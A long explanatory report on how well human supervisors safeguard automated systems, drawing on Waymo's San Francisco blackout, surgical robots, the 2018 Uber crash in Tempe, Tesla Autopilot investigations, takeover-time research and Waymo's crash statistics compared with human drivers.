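On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant that it's safe to go. Waymo told city supervisors that early in the blackout the cars mostly stopped, checked and drove on, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By the evening, Waymo said, the cars were reaching more dark junctions and requesting confirmation more often, answers took longer, and some cars stayed where they were.

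Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is about one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 dark signals the cars crossed, though some of the stops may have been elsewhere. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stuck cars were blocking other driverless cars. Assistants who deal with each car separately are badly placed to clear that kind of blockage.

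The queue also made it harder for people to reach Waymo. City dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline for emergency services and waited 53 minutes on at least one of them, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

Slotkin, who had argued publicly for driverless cars, sees the blackout as a failsafe that worked, since the cars stopped when in doubt and nobody was hurt. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. They can both be right, because stopping probably prevented crashes at the junctions, but a car standing in front of a fire engine has not stopped safely in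 any useful sense. Waymo paused its service that night only after the queue had formed, and it could have taken cars off the road sooner. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of cars in service if necessary.

Waymo responded by having its cars request confirmation less often. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), it gave them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The confirmation checks dated from its early days on the road. The change fits the argument for gradual withdrawal, because thousands of successful crossings are evidence that the check had become less necessary. But Waymo made the change after the queue embarrassed it, and by then the fleet no longer needed the check.

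### Surgeons as the safeguard

No surgical robot on sale operates without a surgeon. Even with the more autonomous ones, the surgeon decides what the machine should do and can stop it. AquaBeam's waterjet, for example, runs only while the surgeon holds down a pedal and watches the prostate on ultrasound. The FDA relies heavily on this oversight. Only 19 of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues counted had clinical test data, though these included six of the seven at autonomy Level 2 or 3.

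Designers expect to keep surgeons involved in operations by future robots too. İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, showed ten clinicians and engineers a design for a tiny robot that would navigate the womb on its own. A doctor would have to approve every step that can't be undone, such as cutting tissue, and could pause the robot, pull it out or switch to conventional surgery. Nobody has built the robot, so the study is evidence of what experts want but doesn't show whether the design works.

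Surgeons have had to finish hundreds of operations without the robot they started with. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA about robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013, a period with well over a million such operations. About three-quarters described malfunctions, such as broken pieces of an instrument falling into the patient. In 7.3% of the reports, or roughly 780 operations, the surgical team switched to a method without the robot. Hospitals don't report every incident, so the true number is probably higher. The reports also include 144 deaths, though a report does not establish that the robot caused the death.

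Surgeons usually switch to open surgery because they meet scar tissue or bleeding and need a larger cut, not because of a fault. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, cite reviews that found fewer of these switches with robots than with ordinary keyhole surgery. The evidence from randomised trials is weaker. In a trial on rectal cancer published in 2017, surgeons switched to open surgery in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of keyhole ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

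These figures come almost entirely from robots that surgeons control. For a robot that cuts by itself, the best record is a German trial of Robodoc, the hip-replacement robot. Matthias Honl and colleagues (2003) reported that the system failed in 13 of 74 operations (18%) and the surgeon finished by hand. Without a surgeon in the room, those 13 patients would have been left with a half-finished hip. But of the 61 patients whose operations the robot completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with three of the 80 patients whom surgeons operated on by hand. The surgeons could step in when the robot failed, but they did not prevent the additional dislocations after operations it completed, perhaps because nothing looked wrong at the time.

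Wu and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at a medical centre in Nashville, and all of them expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot did the work. Of the 50, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have an operation in which the robot did some steps by itself, but only 14% were if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. Several feared a glitch that the surgeon would notice too late. One woman said she would ride in an autonomous car but did not want a fully autonomous robot operating on her while she was under anaesthetic.

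The group was small and came from one hospital, and fewer than one in ten of the people the researchers contacted took part. The interviewers had also described the benefits of such robots beforehand, which may have made people more willing. The interviews suggest that a company would struggle to sell surgery without a surgeon in the room, but they can't show whether the surgeon's presence makes the operation safer.

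### What would have happened without the human

The main objection to this evidence is that it rarely shows what would have happened without human intervention. A report that a safety driver took over, or that a surgeon switched to open surgery, doesn't establish whether the machine would have recovered by itself or whether the person made things worse. If over 99.9% of Waymo's disengagements were harmless, a list of interventions is almost useless for counting the accidents prevented. Companies also have reasons to describe the human role in ways that suit them, stressing their careful safety drivers during testing and how little their assistants do when selling driverless rides.

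Waymo's simulations partly address this objection. They estimate that the software would have had a small but real number of extra collisions. Waymo's later removal of the safety drivers is a stronger reply, because it is the closest anyone has come to a direct test. By the company's own figures, its cars without drivers have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. This suggests that Waymo did not remove the safety drivers too early, but it can't show that they were necessary before then.

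The blackout was an accidental test of remote assistance. When help was slow, the cars stood still, and there are no reports that they crashed. At least at dark traffic lights, then, the assistants seem mainly to keep the service moving, while the car prevents collisions by itself. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the sensible question is whether the car and its assistant are safe enough together. The school bus case supports him, since neither the car nor the assistant alone would have failed in quite the same way.

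There is no such test for surgery. When STAR sewed bowel in live pigs, operators corrected the stitches it missed, and nobody let the robot continue without corrections to see whether the bowel would leak. A hospital could not ethically do that with a patient. Researchers could simulate the rest of an operation after the surgeon steps in, as Waymo did with its disengagements, but a few seconds of traffic are much easier to simulate than bleeding tissue.

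## The case that human supervisors are a weak safeguard

Waymo's safety drivers in Arizona took the wheel at least once every 226 miles, so they had regular practice. Safety drivers would get less practice in a better car. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the consequences of losing practice before Waymo or da Vinci existed, writing about industrial plants where computers had taken over most of the operators' work.

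In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner, overshooting back and forth instead of bringing it to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. Takeovers also happen when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing, but a supervisor who has to act at once has no time for this.

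Checking a computer is harder still when a company installed it because it decides faster and more accurately than the operator, who then can't verify its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

A less attentive supervisor could cancel out the safety gained from better software. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99 out of 100, so one error gets through every million miles. If the software becomes ten times as reliable but the driver now catches only 90 out of 100, the rate of uncaught errors stays the same. If the driver catches only 80, the rate doubles.

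Three decades later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reexamined three fields that depend heavily on technology. The machines had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained.

### Sustained attention and automation complacency

Bainbridge's evidence on attention came from Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s studied why British radar operators missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved in equal steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That overstates Mackworth's results, since his volunteers still caught nearly three out of four signals after two hours. But a supervisor who misses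 a quarter of a machine's dangerous errors is a poor safeguard, and the double jumps came far more often than a modern car's errors do.

Automation complacency is the decline in attention of a person watching a machine that is nearly always right, and it can happen even if the person isn't tired. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers a simplified flight simulation in which they did two tasks by hand while a computer handled a third and sometimes failed. Volunteers caught far fewer of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing, and the gap opened after about 20 minutes. When watching the computer was their only task, they caught its failures easily.

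Complacency therefore seems to be partly a choice supervisors make about where to direct their attention, and a reasonable one, since nearly every check on a reliable machine finds no error.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 on a Sunday night, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The timings in the table come from the car's data and an inward-facing camera, as reported by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

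| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected her about 107 metres ahead and classed her as a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classed her as an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Classed her as a vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicted that this "vehicle" would drive along the next lane | Looking down |
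| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicted that the bicycle would ride along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle directly in its path, with no room left to steer around, and began a one-second hold on braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
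| 0.2 | Ended the hold, sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the driver took the wheel | Turned the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and the software had her position for more than five seconds. But whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

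Uber's engineers had added the one-second hold to keep the car from braking violently for false alarms, which were frequent. The hold was meant to give the software time to check and the driver time to act, but the driver got no alert when it began. The engineers had also capped the software's braking at 7 metres per second squared, although the Volvo could manage about 9 on that road. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the hold began, and stopping in that distance would have taken about 8.3. Because the software could not avoid the crash within its cap, Uber's design did not let it brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

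The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo made the braking system, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing institute, reproduced the crash on a closed course, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

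Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost, for failures that develop within seconds. Uber instead removed the automatic response and relied on a person in the situation where a person has the least time to react.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez spent 34% of the driving time looking down at the bottom of the console, and she looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On her previous lap of the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

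Vasquez was apparently already glancing down before the car reached a public road, on a route she had completed 73 times, so her lapse doesn't look like the gradual loss of attention that Mackworth measured. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It could equally be called misconduct, because she knew Uber banned phones. But the problem was wider than one careless employee, since Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule in the eleven months before March 2018, even though supervisors rarely looked at the videos.

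Supervisors can evidently become complacent long before a machine is reliable. In the week of the crash, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions.

### Who was prosecuted

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her.

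Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county, whose attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her one-page letter gives no reasons. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, reports that the case then went back to the first office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

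In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyers' argument that she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the show was playing on another phone, on the passenger seat. They also said Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

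### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Google learned around 2013 how badly people supervise cars, when it let employees use its motorway system on their commutes and filmed them. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company had found people napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones. Google gave up on selling a supervised system and worked only on cars that need no driver.

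Tesla's Autopilot relies on customers to supervise it, and they have no training and no employer checking on them. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and later widened it to cover how the system keeps drivers engaged.

The regulator looked at 956 crashes and, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, set aside more than half because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off, someone else was at fault or the crash was not relevant. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The regulator found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds before 19 of those, long enough for a car at 70 mph to cover more than 300 metres.

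When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Thirteen fatal crashes over billions of miles can't show that Autopilot was more dangerous than driving by hand, but they do show that a driver with several seconds to react may still do nothing.

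Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023, nearly all of its cars on American roads. In its defect report, quoted by NHTSA, Tesla conceded that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings and more checks. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose automatic steering, Teslarati reported. But part of the remedy was optional and easy for owners to reverse. Some updated cars then crashed, so the regulator opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked.

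### Supervised driving systems in 2026

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can also drive on city streets, but it is still Level 2 in customers' cars. It now checks attention mainly with a camera that follows the driver's eyes, which is harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor. Tesla has been inconsistent about what it asks of drivers. In December 2025 Musk wrote that the newest version would let them text at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most American states ban texting while driving, with or without such a system.

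Two federal investigations of FSD were open in early 2026. One, into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, covered 2.9 million vehicles and 62 complaints, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Many drivers said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically.

The other investigation concerned fog, sun glare and dust, which can blind the cameras that FSD depends on. The software is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that regulators found crashes in which the warning did not come in time, and upgraded the investigation to cover more than 3.2 million cars. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nine crashes are under review. Bainbridge had asked who notices when the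 alarm system itself isn't working. In these cars only the driver can notice, and the driver has learned to expect an alarm.

Deaths have continued. In October 2026, Tesla's data confirmed that its driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man (Lambert 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). A month later, federal filings showed three more fatal crashes with the system engaged (Hill and Parkinson 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). "Engaged" doesn't mean that the system caused the crash, and the public records are so heavily redacted that outsiders can't tell what the software or the driver did.

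Since July 2026, the European Union has required every new car sold there to have a system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not the car can steer itself. At higher speeds, the system must warn drivers once they have looked away for about three and a half seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 110 metres in that time.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have measured takeovers in many experiments, mostly in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the simulated car drives itself along a motorway while the volunteer watches the road, reads or plays a game. The car then signals the volunteer to take over, often because of a crash or a closed lane ahead, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer.

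In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and when the request to take over came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking away from the road. Response times also varied most between people in the conditions with the slowest averages. A safe system has to allow for the slowest drivers, so the average understates the problem.

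The average takeover time is also a poor guide to how well drivers take over. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle and others seven. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally did worse, for example by changing lanes without checking properly. The table shows how far a car travels at 70 mph (about 31 metres per second) during several measured times. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over without any emergency, and Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) measured how long drivers took to steer steadily again.

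| Measurement | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies | 2.7 seconds | 85 metres |
| Median unhurried takeover, no other task (Eriksson and Stanton) | 4.6 seconds | 143 metres |
| Median unhurried takeover, while reading (Eriksson and Stanton) | 6.1 seconds | 190 metres |
| Slowest driver (Eriksson and Stanton) | 25.7 seconds | 800 metres |
| Until steering was steady again (Merat and colleagues) | 35 to 40 seconds | 1.1 to 1.25 kilometres |

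Once the driver starts braking, a car that can brake as hard as the Tempe Volvo needs another 54 metres to stop from 70 mph, so a driver with the average takeover time needs about 140 metres in all.

Real drivers could do better than these volunteers because they have more reason to be careful. But they could also do worse, because volunteers in a simulator know that something is going to happen. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who had already taken over once in an experiment were faster the next time, and a driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year has had no such practice.

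### Colonoscopists who got used to AI help

Loss of skill takes longer to appear than loss of attention and is harder to study. The most widely discussed study is a Polish one on colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

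Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the software. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

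A fall of six percentage points is large, and chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 examinations, with and without the software, in the three months after it was introduced, up from 795 before, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

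One of the study's figures suggests that something other than loss of skill may have been involved. With the software's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from the 28.4% they had managed alone before it arrived. Loss of skill could explain why they did worse without the software, but it is a less natural explanation for why they did no better with it than they had before. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is small enough to be chance, but three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The study is a good reason to run a proper trial, but only weak evidence that the trial would find the same effect.

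Pilots have had much longer to lose their skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill, contrary to what Bainbridge would have predicted. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If drivers and surgeons are like pilots, they will handle the controls well enough when they take over from a machine but be slow to understand the situation.

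### The nearest human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish offers an explanation for why Vasquez was the only person in court. She compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The human protects the technology and the company behind it, because blame lands on the nearest person, who often had little control over what went wrong.

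Elish's main examples are older than driverless cars. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation, cut back the emergency cooling, and received much of the early blame. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she objects that public accounts focused on those mistakes and overlooked the designers who had put people in that position.

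The Tempe crash fits the crumple zone argument only in part. Uber's engineers switched off the emergency braking, and its managers removed the second employee and seldom checked the videos, yet no court considered any of this. But Vasquez had more control than a crumple zone implies. She had a working brake pedal, a clear view and, by the NTSB's calculation, enough time to react. She can fairly be blamed for watching television at the wheel, and Uber for a system that depended on her never doing so. The Florida jury divided responsibility in a roughly similar way, putting a third of the blame on Tesla and two-thirds on the driver.

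In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee software used in official decisions, such as programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect, since they often accept bad advice and override good advice. He argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that the system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to open its case to public review.

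Arizona's rules in March 2018 illustrate his concern. Seventeen days before Herzberg died, the governor ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars could reach a safe stop if something failed. Companies with a person in the car did not have to file anything. The state treated a human in the driver's seat as a sufficient safeguard and did not ask how Uber would make sure that person was watching.

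Green's evidence comes mostly from people judging predictions at a desk, which is a different task from driving. He also says less about software that is still learning. Waymo's simulations suggest that its safety drivers prevented dozens of collisions, so dropping a state's requirement for them in 2018 would probably have made testing more dangerous. It would be better to require evidence that the supervision works.

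### How far the remedies help

After the crash, Uber adopted most of the remedies that critics suggest. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and installed a camera that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds and that sent the video to a supervisor. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. But it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, and it sold the business two years later, so its record can't show whether the changes worked.

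Cameras that track the eyes catch long glances away from the road. Vasquez's 26.5-second glance would have set off the chime on her first lap. But drivers adapt. In a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received nearly 4,000 reminders to pay attention. They soon learned to answer a reminder before it escalated, and kept doing other things in between. That car monitored attention through the steering wheel, a check that is easier to satisfy than a camera's, but a camera can't detect when a driver looking at the road is thinking about something else.

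Most carmakers were not using the better methods. In its first ratings of the safeguards on supervised driving systems, in March 2024, the IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

There is good laboratory evidence for shorter shifts. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Uber's new limit was two hours, four times as long as those watches. It would have made no difference in Tempe, where Vasquez had been on the road for 39 minutes and was distracted from the start.

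Vasquez's lawyers said a second supervisor would have prevented the crash. Uber had dropped the second employee about five months earlier, after giving the driver a tablet for recording unusual events, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two. A colleague in the next seat would surely have made it harder to watch television, and would have taken over the tablet, leaving the driver only to watch the car. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people watch a machine well when watching is their only task.

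Two people can still miss the same thing, however. Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls when its autopilot switched off. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, compared volunteers flying a simulator alone and in pairs. When the automated system failed to flag a problem, pairs were as likely as individuals to miss it. Training people about this tendency made them less likely to follow the system's wrong advice, but no better at spotting problems it had not flagged.

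Zhang and colleagues found that alerts shorten takeover times, but alerts work only if the machine detects its own problem early enough. Uber's software sounded its alert a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg. In Volvo's simulation, the car's standard collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, slightly less than the average takeover time in the experiments. Its automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and, in most of the simulated versions, would have saved her without the driver's help. Uber left both systems on when it resumed testing.

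## What crash records show when the driver is removed

The two arguments about human oversight lead to different predictions about removing the driver. Crashes should rise if safety drivers were still catching serious errors, but change little if people are bad at watching reliable machines and the software is good enough. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, enough to compare them with human drivers on most kinds of crash.

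Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, including many minor collisions that a human driver would not report to the police. Waymo and outside researchers take their crash counts from these reports. NHTSA does not collect mileage with them, so the mileage figures come from Waymo.

### Three comparisons with human drivers

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) published the main peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They compared Waymo's record with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these are not reported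 to police.

The comparison between Waymo and human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the human record has one crash but two crashed vehicles. A Waymo that hits someone else's car adds one vehicle to Waymo's record. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

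The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Kusano and colleagues also found about 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. This difference was statistically significant but based on very few crashes.

The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with Swiss Re's claims data for human drivers living in the same zip codes. People make a liability claim against the party they say caused the damage, so this measure mostly leaves out crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo. Waymo had nine claims for property damage, compared with about 78 expected for human drivers, and two for bodily injury, compared with about 26.

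In September 2026 Waymo updated its own comparison to cover all 271 million miles, now including Atlanta, using much the same method as Kusano and colleagues. The table shows the three comparisons. Kusano and colleagues calculated the intervals in the first two rows. The other intervals are approximate, calculated from Waymo's published figures by treating the human rate as exactly known.

| Comparison | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
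|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 56.7 million miles | Injury crashes with another vehicle at an intersection | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Kusano and colleagues, 56.7 million miles | The same type of crash, if any airbag inflated | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 25.3 million miles | Property damage claims | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 25.3 million miles | Bodily injury claims | 92% | 72% to 99% |
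| Waymo, 271 million miles | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Crashes in which any airbag inflated | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last row means about three such crashes for Waymo, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, and in nearly half of them one vehicle ran into the back of another. Waymo's advantage is among its smallest for this type of crash, with 48% fewer than human drivers. A car can do little to stop someone from hitting it from behind, although braking unexpectedly may make such a crash more likely.

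Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between Waymo's injury crashes and an estimate for human drivers, so it depends on the estimate. If the estimate did not correct for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

### Is the comparison fair?

Hawkins reported for The Verge in March 2026 that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury or an inflated airbag, and it publishes a list of the federal reports it used so that anyone can repeat the count. A fairer complaint is that Waymo chooses which results to put first. In June 2025 it refocused its safety page on the most severe outcomes and moved minor crashes to the downloads (Waymo, 2025). Its advantage over human drivers is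 smaller for minor crashes. An earlier study covering 7.1 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. The choice is defensible because serious crashes matter more.

Waymo's cars are compared with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring how its cars change the current level of danger, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. But the United Kingdom's legal standard is a careful and competent driver, and many passengers would compare a Waymo with their own driving. To match Waymo's rate, a driver would need to have injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average, which would be hard, though some careful drivers may manage it.

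Waymo can compare its cars with a model of an attentive driver in individual crashes. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive person would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation.

In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car exactly as dangerous as the average Phoenix driver would therefore look 71% safer than the average San Francisco driver. Waymo avoids this error by using local benchmarks. Its own rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so its 90% reduction in San Francisco is due in large part to the high human rate there. Some of the difference between cities in human rates may reflect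 how often people report injuries to the police, and Waymo accepts that reporting differs between cities. Airbag crashes are a useful check because airbags inflate whether or not anybody reports pain, and the overall reduction in those crashes is also 82%.

The human drivers in the comparison had the same weather as Waymo's cars, so easy weather doesn't explain the gap. But none of the cities gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how a Waymo would do in a Minneapolis winter. The benchmark also ignores the time of day. Human drivers crash more at night, so the comparison slightly understates Waymo's advantage if its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and may overstate it otherwise.

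Waymo's cars are also newer than most cars on the road, and new cars brake automatically in emergencies. To account for this, the insurance study compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

Waymo's injury count is probably lower because some of its cars drive empty, with no occupants to injure. In California last summer, they drove nearly half their miles without a rider. But airbags inflate even in an empty car, and pedestrians can be hurt whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark.

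The largest gap in the crash records concerns deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, for the reasons Kalra and Paddock gave in 2016. Any deaths are included in its three serious crashes in 271 million miles, which is encouraging. But fatal crashes often involve higher speeds and more rural roads than crashes that injure, so a low injury rate doesn't guarantee an equally low death rate.

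### What outsiders found in the federal reports

The most useful independent check came in July 2026 from the IIHS, a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the federal reports with state records of police-reported crashes in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

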